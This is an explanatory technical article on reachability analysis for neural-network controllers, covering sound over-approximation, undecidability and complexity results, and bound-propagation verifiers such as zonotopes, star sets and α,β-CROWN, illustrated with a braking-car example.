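# Reachability analysis for learned controllers: sound bounds on what a control loop can reach

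## What a reachable set is and what a sound bound promises

Reachability analysis computes the set of states that a moving system can reach from any starting state in a given range, under any disturbance within given limits. It does not predict which path the system will take. If the computed set contains no failure, such as a collision or a fall, then the system as its equations describe it cannot fail.

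Reachability analysis grew out of model checking, the automatic search through every state of a finite system, which dates from the early 1980s and is now routine in hardware design. According to Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, researchers began extending it to continuous motion in the 1990s, and the first tools for nontrivial dynamics followed in the early 2000s. Most of industry still relies on simulation and testing.

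A learned controller is a neural network trained to turn the current state of a system into an action. Such networks often perform very well in tests. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that good test results are not enough for driving, robotics and power systems, and that designers should also want a formal proof of stability or safety.

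### A car that brakes for an obstacle

Suppose a neural network controls the brakes of a car approaching a stationary obstacle. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) analysed such a system, with a network trained by reinforcement learning. The example here uses simpler, invented figures to keep the arithmetic short.

The state is the list of numbers that, together with the forces acting, fixes how the system moves next. For the car it is the distance *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v*. The plant is the physical system under control, described by equations of motion. While the car is moving, these are

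ḋ = −v,  v̇ = −u + w

where the dots mean rates of change, *u* is the deceleration that the network commands and *w* is a disturbance: a slope, a wet patch, worn brake pads. Nobody knows *w* in advance, but suppose it always lies between −0.5 and +0.5 m/s². Suppose also that the brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s².

The network takes in *d* and *v* and outputs the command *u*, which slows the car. This changes *d* and *v*, and the new values become the network's next input. A plant and controller connected this way form a closed loop, which *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) calls a neural feedback loop.

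The control loop makes the problem hard. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes closed-loop verification from open-loop verification, which takes a set of inputs and checks the network's outputs once. An open-loop proof might establish that the network commands braking of at least 6 m/s² whenever the obstacle is within 52 metres. Whether the car then stops in time also depends on the plant and on dozens of successive commands.

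A digital controller issues those commands at fixed intervals, say every 0.1 seconds. Each time, it reads the state, computes one command and holds it until the next reading. Engineers call this sample-and-hold, and the interval is the control period. At 20 m/s the car travels two metres on each command, whatever happens in the meantime. The analysis also needs a time horizon, the length of time it covers, and five seconds is enough for the car.

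### Reachable sets, forward and backward

Suppose the car starts between 50 and 52 metres from the obstacle, at a speed between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s. Call this start set X₀, and call the range of permitted disturbances W. The reachable set at time *t* is then

R(t) = { ξ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, and w(s) ∈ W for every s from 0 to t }

where ξ(t; x₀, w) is the state at time *t* on the trajectory that starts at x₀ and meets the disturbance w. In words, R(t) holds every state the car can be in at that moment, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. If time runs in discrete steps the definition becomes a recursion, as in the work of Everett and colleagues: the next reachable set is what the closed loop makes of the present one.

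If the trained network never commands less than 6 m/s² of braking on the way to a stop, then after one second the car's speed is between 11 and 15 m/s and its distance is between about 32 and 37 metres. Every possible run passes through this region of states, though we don't know where in the region a given run will be.

The reachable tube is the union of the reachable sets over a time interval. Safety proofs normally need the tube because a collision can happen between two control updates. For the car, the unsafe set contains the states in which the distance has reached zero and the car is still moving. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, a 2024 paper on a braking car whose neural network controller takes images as input, uses the same criterion.

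The analysis can also start from the failure and work backward. The backward reachable tube holds all states from which the system can enter a target set within the horizon. If the analysis lets the controller choose its best response, the tube shrinks to the states from which even that response cannot guarantee avoiding the target. At 20 m/s, with full braking and the worst disturbance, the car needs 20² / (2 × 7.5) ≈ 26.7 metres to stop, so every closer state at that speed is in this smaller tube. For a network that always commands exactly 6 m/s² of braking, the tube extends to 36.4 metres. Between those distances, the network may not stop the car in time, but a better controller would.

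A forward set is useful for checking whether a particular range of starting states is safe, while a backward tube shows where safety holds in general (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, 2026). In classical systems, a change of variables turns one computation into the other. Everett and colleagues point out that this does not work with a neural network in the loop, because its weight matrices and activation functions generally have no inverse.

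### One trajectory, many trajectories, all of them

A simulation integrates the equations from one initial state under one disturbance and produces one trajectory. This prediction is only as good as the guess about the disturbance. Testing repeats this thousands of times, but no finite number of runs can cover every case, because the initial states fill a continuous range and the disturbance *w* can vary over time in uncountably many ways. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) describes reachability computation as a way to get the effect of exhaustive simulation without running every simulation.

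Gaps between tests deserve more suspicion than usual when the controller is a neural network, because it may behave well at two neighbouring states and differently at a state between them. It is well known that a barely visible change to an image can make a trained classifier fail, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) recall in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the report of an annual exercise in which research groups run their verification tools on shared benchmarks.

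Testing is still useful because a single unsafe run shows that the controller is unsafe, and looking for one takes less work than proving that none exists. Manganaris and colleagues note that such searches, known as falsification, scale better to realistic systems and need fewer assumptions about the network. However, failing to find an unsafe run doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

### Soundness runs one way

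Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for general nonlinear systems, and for many classes of system, whether a state is reachable is undecidable. Practical methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. A method is sound if the set it computes always includes every state that the modelled system can reach.

If a sound over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set inside it, so the modelled system is safe. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain unsafe states that the system can reach or consist entirely of states that it never reaches.

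The car example illustrates both cases. Suppose a precise method proves that the network always commands at least 6 m/s² of braking. The worst disturbance reduces this by 0.5 m/s², so the fastest car, at 20.5 m/s, needs 20.5² / (2 × 5.5) ≈ 38.2 metres to stop. The car starts at least 50 metres away, so at least 11.8 metres remain and the proof succeeds.

A cruder method applied to the same network establishes only that the command is at least 4.5 m/s², a bound that is sound but loose. The worst-case net deceleration drops to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to about 52.5 metres, and the computed set reaches the obstacle after four seconds at a speed of 4.5 m/s. No car in the model actually does this. The crash is an artefact of the loose bound, and the method provides no way to distinguish it from a real one.

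Conservatism is how much larger the computed set is than the true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all conceivable states is always a sound over-approximation. Keeping the set small as well is harder, especially in a closed loop, where too large a set of states yields too large a set of commands, which yields a still larger set of states at the next step. In Tran and colleagues' braking system, an earlier method based on polyhedra accumulated error so quickly that it could not prove the safety property at all. Their own method, which tracks which command belongs to which state, found the whole region of starting conditions for which the system was provably safe.

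An over-approximation can also prove that a system reaches a goal, provided the entire set at the final time lies inside the goal region. Everett and colleagues combine this condition with safety in a reach-avoid property, which requires that the final set lie inside the goal and that no set along the way overlap a forbidden region. A loose bound can make either check fail even when the real system satisfies both conditions.

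Under-approximations lie inside the true reachable set, so if one of them intersects the unsafe set, the system can fail. They are less common in practice than over-approximations.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verification tool returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the tool has proved the property. "Falsified" means it has found a counterexample, a particular starting state and disturbance that lead to a violation. "Unknown" means it has done neither.

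A verdict of "falsified" needs care too, because simulations contain numerical error and a narrow violation might not be real. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first tries random simulations. When one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis before reporting a violation, because "simulations are not sound", as Sasaki and colleagues put it.

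A verdict of "unknown" means that the proof attempt was inconclusive, not that the controller is probably unsafe. A benchmark from the same 2026 exercise illustrates this. A network has to keep the angles and angular speeds of a two-link pendulum within limits for one second. For the controller labelled "less robust", CORA stopped after about six seconds with the verdict unknown, but two other tools proved that the controller keeps the modelled pendulum within those limits. CROWN-Reach split the start set into 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, while JuliaReach split it into 72 and took almost 14 minutes.

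### What every guarantee assumes

"Within the model" is an important restriction. Another benchmark in that exercise resembles the running example. A network controls a car that follows another, and the car in front suddenly slows. The following car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, a total of about 52 metres at the start. All four participating tools verified this, each in under four seconds. The theorem covers initial gaps between 79 and 100 metres, speeds within narrow ranges, and the next five seconds, with the lead car's acceleration command fixed at −2, so it does not cover a lead car that brakes harder.

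The start set and the horizon are at least easy to see, but a short horizon can make a result sound better than it is. With the crude bound from the braking example, even the worst-case car covers only 43.5 metres in the first three seconds. This verifies "no collision within three seconds", but at four seconds the same computed set includes a collision.

The limits on the disturbance are a judgement about real-world conditions. If a patch of ice reduces braking by 3 m/s² and the analysis allowed for a reduction of only 0.5 m/s², the proof is still correct but doesn't cover that case.

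The plant model is usually the weakest part of the guarantee. Tran and colleagues fitted a linear model to the behaviour of a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and checked the fit by testing. Their safety proof covers the linear model. Only those tests support extending it to the simulated car, and it would apply even less directly to a real car. Althoff and colleagues describe a partial remedy called reachset conformance checking, in which engineers widen the uncertainty in a model until its reachable sets contain every recorded behaviour of the real system. The system can still behave in unrecorded ways that fall outside those sets.

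The model also includes the timing of the control loop. One tool in the 2026 exercise, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, in which the network updates its command at every instant. It found a violation on a single-pendulum benchmark, while the other three tools, which held each command for 0.05 seconds, all verified the property. These results don't contradict each other, because the different timings define different closed loops, even with the same network and pendulum.

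Two families of methods produce these guarantees. Set propagation is a form of abstract interpretation, which runs a computation on sets that enclose all possible values instead of on single values. It passes an enclosing set through the network and the plant, one control period at a time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game and solves a partial differential equation for a value function. The sign of this function shows the states from which the controller can avoid failure.

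Reachability methods are judged by how conservative their bounds are and how well they scale. The classical method for solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation uses a grid over the state space, so the computation required grows steeply with each added dimension. Set propagation can handle more dimensions, but Manganaris and colleagues find that it has succeeded with learned controllers mostly on small simulated systems with highly accurate models, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

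## What theory proves impossible or hard

In the 1990s researchers proved that reachability over unlimited time is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. This means that no algorithm can answer every instance of the question correctly in finite time, even with unlimited computing power. A heated room is a simple hybrid system because its temperature follows one equation while the heater is on and another while it is off. According to *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016), the problem is undecidable even for systems with two state variables that just jump from state to state by a piecewise affine map, which applies a different linear formula in each of several regions.

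In those results, the difficulty comes from the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that simplifying the plant does not make reachability tractable when a neural network is in control.

### A control loop that runs a program

Their closed loop moves in discrete steps. With N for the network and P for the plant, step *k* is

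uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁),  xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

The controller N is a ReLU network. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which replaces negative values with zero. The start states and the target states each form a polyhedron, a region bounded by flat faces. The question is whether some start state leads into the target, with no limit on the number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that this question is undecidable even for a plant as simple as P(x, u) = u, which adopts the command as its next state.

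Their proof makes the loop imitate a two-counter machine, a primitive computer from Marvin Minsky's work of the 1960s. Its memory is two counters, c₀ and c₁, each holding a whole number that is zero or more. Its program is a numbered list of instructions. INC(i) adds one to counter i, and DEC(i) subtracts one unless the counter is already zero. JZ(i, ℓ) jumps to line ℓ if counter i is zero and otherwise goes on to the next line. STOP ends the run. Here is a short program:

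- 0: INC(0)
- 1: INC(0)
- 2: JZ(0, 5)
- 3: DEC(0)
- 4: JZ(1, 2)
- 5: STOP

The program counts up to two and back down. Counter 1 is always zero, so line 4 always jumps back to line 2, and the machine reaches STOP after nine steps. If line 3 were INC(0) instead, counter 0 would grow forever and the machine would never stop. It is easy to see whether a six-line program like this one stops, but no algorithm can decide this for every two-counter program. The halting problem is therefore undecidable for two-counter machines.

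Three numbers describe the machine at any moment: the current line, *pc*, and the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann use these as the state of the control loop and build a network that turns each state into the next one. Every instruction becomes a small network, which they call a gadget. Line 2 of the program, for example, needs a neuron *a* that outputs 1 when *pc* is 2 and 0 on any other line. Another neuron, *z*, outputs 1 only if counter 0 is also zero. One way to write them is

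a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(pc − 2) − ReLU(2 − pc)),  z = ReLU(a − c₀)

The new line number is then pc′ = pc + a + 2z, and the counters stay as they are. Three cases show how it works:

| pc | c₀ | a | z | pc′ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | jump to line 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | go on to the next line |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | no change, because another line is active |

The other instructions are simpler. INC(0) adds its own *a* to both *pc* and c₀. DEC(0) adds its own *a* to *pc* and replaces c₀ with ReLU(c₀ − a).

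A feedforward network evaluates all its gadgets at every step, whichever line is active. A program of *k* lines has *k* − 1 gadgets, since STOP needs none. One of them changes the state and the other *k* − 2 return their input, so the final layer adds all the outputs and subtracts *k* − 2 copies of the input. In the second case of the table, the five gadgets return 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2 as the line number. Their sum is 11, and subtracting four copies of 2 leaves 3. Once the machine reaches STOP, every gadget returns its input, so the state no longer changes.

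One pass through this network carries out one step of the program, and the control loop repeats it. The loop starts at (0, 0, 0), and its target set contains every state where *pc* is the number of the STOP line. The loop reaches the target set exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that decided reachability for all such loops would also solve the halting problem.

### How small the network can be

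The network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. Longer programs need wider layers, but not more of them. The start set is a single state and there is no disturbance, so the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty about either.

Schilling and Zimmermann also proved the result for networks with one hidden layer. They place the six layers side by side in a single wide layer, so one iteration of the original loop takes seven iterations. A 1 cycles through seven extra state variables, which lets the target condition ignore the six intermediate iterations. In this version, the number of inputs and outputs grows with the program.

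Reachability can be undecidable even when the state is bounded, as a car's speed is, and the loop has no counters that grow without limit. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved this for loops whose four state variables always stay between 0 and 1. Their network stores its memory in the base-4 digits of these numbers, using only the digits 1 and 3. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits and encode nothing, so one of the four variables rises above zero as soon as the simulation meets an invalid digit, and stays there. Without this variable, a start state that encodes nothing might reach the target and produce a false answer.

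### What an endless search can settle

An undecidable question may still be semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure always confirms a "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no". For reachability, the procedure checks for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on whether some start state leads to the target in exactly *k* steps, and stops at the first success. If the target is unreachable, the search never ends.

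Each check is an exact simulation when there is one start state, but a polyhedron of start states requires a check to cover infinitely many. Schilling and Zimmermann write real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and use Büchi automata, finite-state machines that accept or reject infinite strings. One automaton accepts exactly the strings that pair an input of the network with its correct output, and another does the same for the plant. Standard constructions chain *k* copies of the two automata together, and an algorithm can then test whether any accepted string encodes a run from the start set to the target. The method covers every plant that such an automaton can represent, including plants that switch between several linear update rules, which can model adaptive cruise control.

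In safety analysis the target is the set of failures, so the search will find a failure if one is reachable but can never confirm that none is. No other procedure can confirm safety in every safe case either, because running it alongside the search would decide whether a failure is reachable, which is undecidable.

### One pass through the network

Without the control loop, the problem is decidable but still hard. The task is then to determine whether some input satisfying one set of linear constraints produces an output satisfying another. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex*, which introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks, that this is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

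Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates this clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 otherwise. The network sums the results for all *m* clauses, and the output constraint requires the total to be *m*. An input that meets this constraint is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

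This works only if the inputs are at or near 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the values in between. Katz and colleagues added a gadget meant to exclude those values. Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that it still admits them, including 0.5. Their replacement gadget computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they didn't show that a suitable input of polynomial length exists whenever there is a suitable input at all. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU passes its value on or outputs zero. Once those choices are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input or rule one out in polynomial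 time.

The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. If *n* stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange proved that when the number of ReLUs is not limited, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

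Worst cases of this kind are a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states. Reluplex still proved several properties of these networks because its search could skip many of the ReLUs.

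### Lower bounds that no longer hold

NP-completeness doesn't establish how long the worst case must take. To derive lower bounds on that time, researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), for example, presents it as a source of such bounds.

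Lower bounds that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) have now lost their support. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ETH is false, which means that its strong version is false too, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The result won't make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is just exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The NP-completeness of network reachability doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

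### Finite horizons

The braking car's network issues fifty commands over the five-second horizon. If ReLU layers can also represent the plant, those fifty steps are equivalent to one network about fifty times as deep, so the reachability question is again in NP.

Bournez and colleagues showed that reachability is NP-complete if every step in the horizon adds to the size of the problem, as it does when a tool works through the steps one at a time. If the horizon is instead written in binary, each extra digit doubles the number of steps, and reachability is complete for NEXP, a class whose hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. With no horizon, reachability is undecidable.

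These results hold even for networks with four neurons per layer and four state variables. The hardness therefore has a different source than in Hamilton-Jacobi grid methods, where computation grows with the number of state variables. Smooth activation functions such as tanh don't remove it. With six neurons per layer, and a small tolerance around the target to avoid borderline cases, the single-pass problem is again NP-complete.

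### Over-approximation and proofs for individual controllers

These theorems rule out an algorithm that always finishes and always answers correctly with "verified" or "falsified". Sound over-approximation is still possible, because a tool that may also answer "unknown" can be sound and always finish.

A sound verifier's bounds determine how often it returns "unknown", but tight bounds can be hard to compute. Bournez and colleagues proved that, for their networks with outputs between 0 and 1, computing the worst-case output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time method must therefore give very loose bounds on some networks. Without a time horizon, no algorithm can guarantee that accuracy, even with unlimited running time.

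Undecidability applies to a whole class of systems, so it may still be possible to prove that an individual controller is safe over unlimited time. One way is to find an invariant set, which is a set of states that the loop can never leave once inside. The set must contain every start state and no failure states.

### Noise and trained networks

The undecidable examples depend on perfect precision. In the construction by Bournez and colleagues, reading one digit of memory multiplies a state variable by four, along with any error in it. After fifty such steps, an error of one part in 10³⁰, smaller than the error in any physical plant's state, grows as large as the variable's entire range.

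*PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) studies systems that don't depend on such precision. A system is robust if any state it can reach under every level of noise, however small, is one it can also reach without noise. Earlier researchers had proved that reachability is decidable for robust systems, even without a time limit. If the noise level that matters is not too small, the problem lies in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Blanc proved that it is among the hardest problems in that class, so it may still take exponential time. The theorem assumes robustness, which an engineer would still have to establish for a given control loop.

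Real controllers run in finite-precision arithmetic, where verification can still be hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying a network in fixed- or floating-point arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification concerns individual bits.

The hardness proofs use networks built to act as programs, not trained controllers. The network in the proof by Bournez and colleagues has to magnify small differences to read its memory, whereas a controller that steers a system towards a set point often shrinks them. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks which never magnify differences avoid the hardest cases over long horizons, but they have not proved it. They also leave open how difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons, the ReLUs that are on for some inputs in the region under study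 and off for others. That number largely determines how long exact verifiers take in practice.

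## Bounding what a neural network can output

Exact questions about a single pass through a network are NP-complete, so most verifiers start by computing a set that contains every possible output. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced this technique, called abstract interpretation, in 1977 as a way to prove facts about a program without running it on every input. For example, an analysis that tracks only signs can conclude that the product of two negative numbers is positive. For the sum of a negative and a positive number, it can conclude only that the result may be any number, which is sound but uninformative.

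The first step in building such an analysis is to choose a family of sets that take little memory to store. Each operation in the program then needs a rule that maps any set of inputs in the family to a set in the family that contains every possible result. If every rule does this, the final set contains every possible output of the program. Feedforward networks suit this treatment because they have no loops and mostly alternate between linear layers and activation functions.

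### Intervals

The simplest method stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If the inputs *x* of a linear layer Wx + b lie between *l* and *u*, its outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b  and  W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and replaces the rest with zero, and W⁻ does the same for the negative weights. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Both rules give the exact range of a single neuron when its inputs vary independently. Error enters because neurons in the same layer share inputs, and intervals don't record this.

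A network with two hidden neurons shows the effect. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1,  y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

Both z₁ and z₂ range from −1 to 3, so both ReLUs output between 0 and 3, and interval arithmetic puts *y* between −3 and 3. For *y* to equal 3, the first neuron would have to output 3 while the second outputs 0. But the first neuron outputs 3 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the second outputs 1. The true range of *y* is −2 to 2, so the computed interval is 1.5 times as wide as the true range.

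The error from using intervals compounds with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split a verifier's work between two GPUs and used intervals for some of the hidden neurons to reduce communication. They compared the resulting output bounds with those from a tighter method on handwritten-digit classifiers. All the bounds were sound, and the two methods gave nearly the same bounds for a network labelled 256×2, but the bounds differed by up to 5.6 for the deeper 256×4 network and by up to 792 for 256×6.

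### One unstable neuron

A ReLU that is always on or always off over the region is linear there, so a method that handles linear maps exactly adds no error at that neuron. The error comes from unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

Take a neuron whose input *z* lies in [−1, 3]. The lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU over this range runs from the point (−1, 0) to the point (3, 3):

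ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 1)

The line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and is furthest from it at the kink, z = 0, where the line gives 0.75 and the ReLU gives 0. For any range from l to u with l < 0 < u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l) and the largest gap is −ul/(u − l). Narrowing the range therefore tightens the bound, and the gap disappears once the range no longer crosses zero.

Every line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. Zonotopes, star sets and linear bound propagation all use the same upper line but differ in their lower bounds.

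### Zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre *c* and a list of generator vectors g₁, …, gₘ. It contains every point

c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₘgₘ

where each ε lies between −1 and 1. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the generators by W and adds b to the centre, which is exact. Correlations survive because several neurons can depend on the same ε, and their contributions can cancel later.

At an unstable ReLU, the standard zonotope rule encloses the function between two parallel lines. For the neuron above these are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75, so the zonotope replaces ReLU(z) with 0.75z + 0.375 + 0.375ε, where ε is new. This allows outputs as low as −0.75, which no ReLU can produce. In the two-neuron network the x₁ terms now cancel:

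y = 1.5x₂ + 0.375ε₃ − 0.375ε₄

The output lies between −2.25 and 2.25. Every unstable neuron adds a generator, so the description grows as it passes through the network. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT (a French tool) are built mainly on zonotopes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe both in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report of an annual contest.

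### Star sets

Tran and colleagues used star sets to verify their braking system. A star set also has a centre *c* and a list of vectors, but its coefficients only have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It contains the points *c* + *Va* for which *Pa* ≤ *q*, where the columns of *V* are the vectors and *a* lists the coefficients. A linear layer changes only *c* and *V*, and the result is again exact.

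Star sets can also treat an unstable ReLU exactly by splitting the star in two. One part adds the inequality z ≥ 0 and keeps *z*, while the other adds z ≤ 0 and sets the output to zero. With *n* unstable neurons, this can produce 2ⁿ stars, though many combinations often cannot occur. In the two-neuron network, both neurons are off only at the point (−1, 0), so three stars are enough.

The cheaper alternative keeps one star and adds a new variable *h* for the neuron's output, with three inequalities:

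h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ 0.75(z + 1)

A star set can bound a ReLU's output with three linear constraints, which describe a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU over the neuron's input range. But finding the range of a neuron then requires solving a linear program, whereas for a zonotope it takes only a sum. Two tools based on star sets, nnenum and NNV, therefore try coarse sets first and move to exact ones only if the proof fails. When a property is false, NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of inputs that violate it.

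### Linear bound propagation

The methods of the CROWN family store two linear functions of the network's input, one below the output and one above it. They find these by working backward from the output. To bound *y* from above in the two-neuron network, the first ReLU has a positive coefficient and needs its upper line, while the second has a negative coefficient and needs its lower line:

y ≤ 0.75(z₁ + 1) − αz₂ = (0.75 − α)x₁ + (0.75 + α)x₂ + 1.5 − α

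The largest value of the right-hand side over the input box is 2.25 + |0.75 − α|. For a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It needs a range for each unstable ReLU before it can draw that ReLU's lines. According to Li and colleagues, the simplest and tightest way to get these ranges is to run the same backward pass from every hidden neuron.

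A common default for the slope α is 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. Here that is 1, which gives a bound of 2.5. The variant α-CROWN adjusts every slope by gradient steps to tighten the bound. Here the best slope is 0.75, which gives a bound of 2.25. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the bound remains sound if the optimisation stops early, though it may be looser.

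By symmetry the lower bounds mirror the upper ones, so the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Area of the enclosure of one ReLU on [−1, 3] | Computed range of *y* | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 12 | −3 to 3 | 6 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | 2 | −2.5 to 2.5 | 5 |
| Linear bounds, optimised slope | 3 | −2.25 to 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Zonotope | 3 | −2.25 to 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Star set, one triangle per neuron | 1.5 | −2.25 to 2.25 | 4.5 |
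| Exact | 0 | −2 to 2 | 4 |

A line with slope 1 bounds the single neuron more tightly than one with slope 0.75, but gives a wider range for the network's output. The best line for a neuron depends on what later layers do with its output, so α-CROWN optimises the slopes to tighten the final bound.

Linear bounds also exist for operations other than ReLU. Li and colleagues list rules for tanh, sine, division and many others. Where a function curves in only one direction, a chord bounds it on one side and a tangent on the other. Planes bound the product of two variables in a similar way. The equations of motion of many plants consist of such operations, so the same backward pass can compute bounds for the plant as well as the network.

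### Branch and bound

Suppose the specification for the two-neuron network is that *y* never exceeds 2.1. The network satisfies it, but the best bound so far is 2.25, so the verdict would be "unknown". Branch and bound splits the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose.

One way is to split on a neuron. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z₁. Bounding the second ReLU from below by z₂, the line of slope 1, then gives y ≤ z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, which is at most 2. Where z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero and y cannot be positive, so a single split proves the property.

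The other way is to split the input box. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which input to split. The first picks the input with the widest range, and the second picks the one whose range times the size of its coefficient in the linear bound is largest. The optimised bound here is 1.5x₂ + 0.75, so the second rule picks x₂. For x₂ between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always on and the bound falls to 2. For x₂ between −1 and 0, it falls to about 0.67. Two pieces are therefore enough, whereas interval bounds alone would need at least ten, because over much of the box they exceed the true maximum by the width of the piece.

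A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "verified" or "falsified". Splitting on neurons can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because enough splits leave only linear parts. As with exact star sets, there can be as many as 2ⁿ of these parts for *n* neurons. If the verifier splits the input instead, halving each of *d* inputs once gives 2ᵈ boxes, which is 32 for a controller with five inputs but far too many for an image. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

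Much recent work aims to visit fewer parts or process each one faster. After a split such as z ≥ 0, a bound computed over the whole input box does not use the new restriction. The variant β-CROWN adds a term βz to the upper bound, with β ≥ 0. The bound stays valid wherever z ≥ 0, and a good choice of β lowers its maximum over the box. A graphics processor can do this arithmetic for tens of thousands of parts at once, which replaces solving a linear program for each part. NeuralSAT, another verifier, records combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out and skips any later branch that contains one. Davis et al. (2026) sped up two verifiers with lookahead, which examines the effect of candidate splits before choosing one.

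The tool α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then computes bounds once without splitting. If neither settles the question, it branches until it has an answer or runs out of time.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

For some properties, such as resistance to small changes in the input, the best verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons, but going beyond a few million remains difficult, according to Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The results that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* show how much depends on the question. These are the scores of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on five sets of problems:

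| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

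Each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of 116 seconds. Verifying the same properties had originally taken anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

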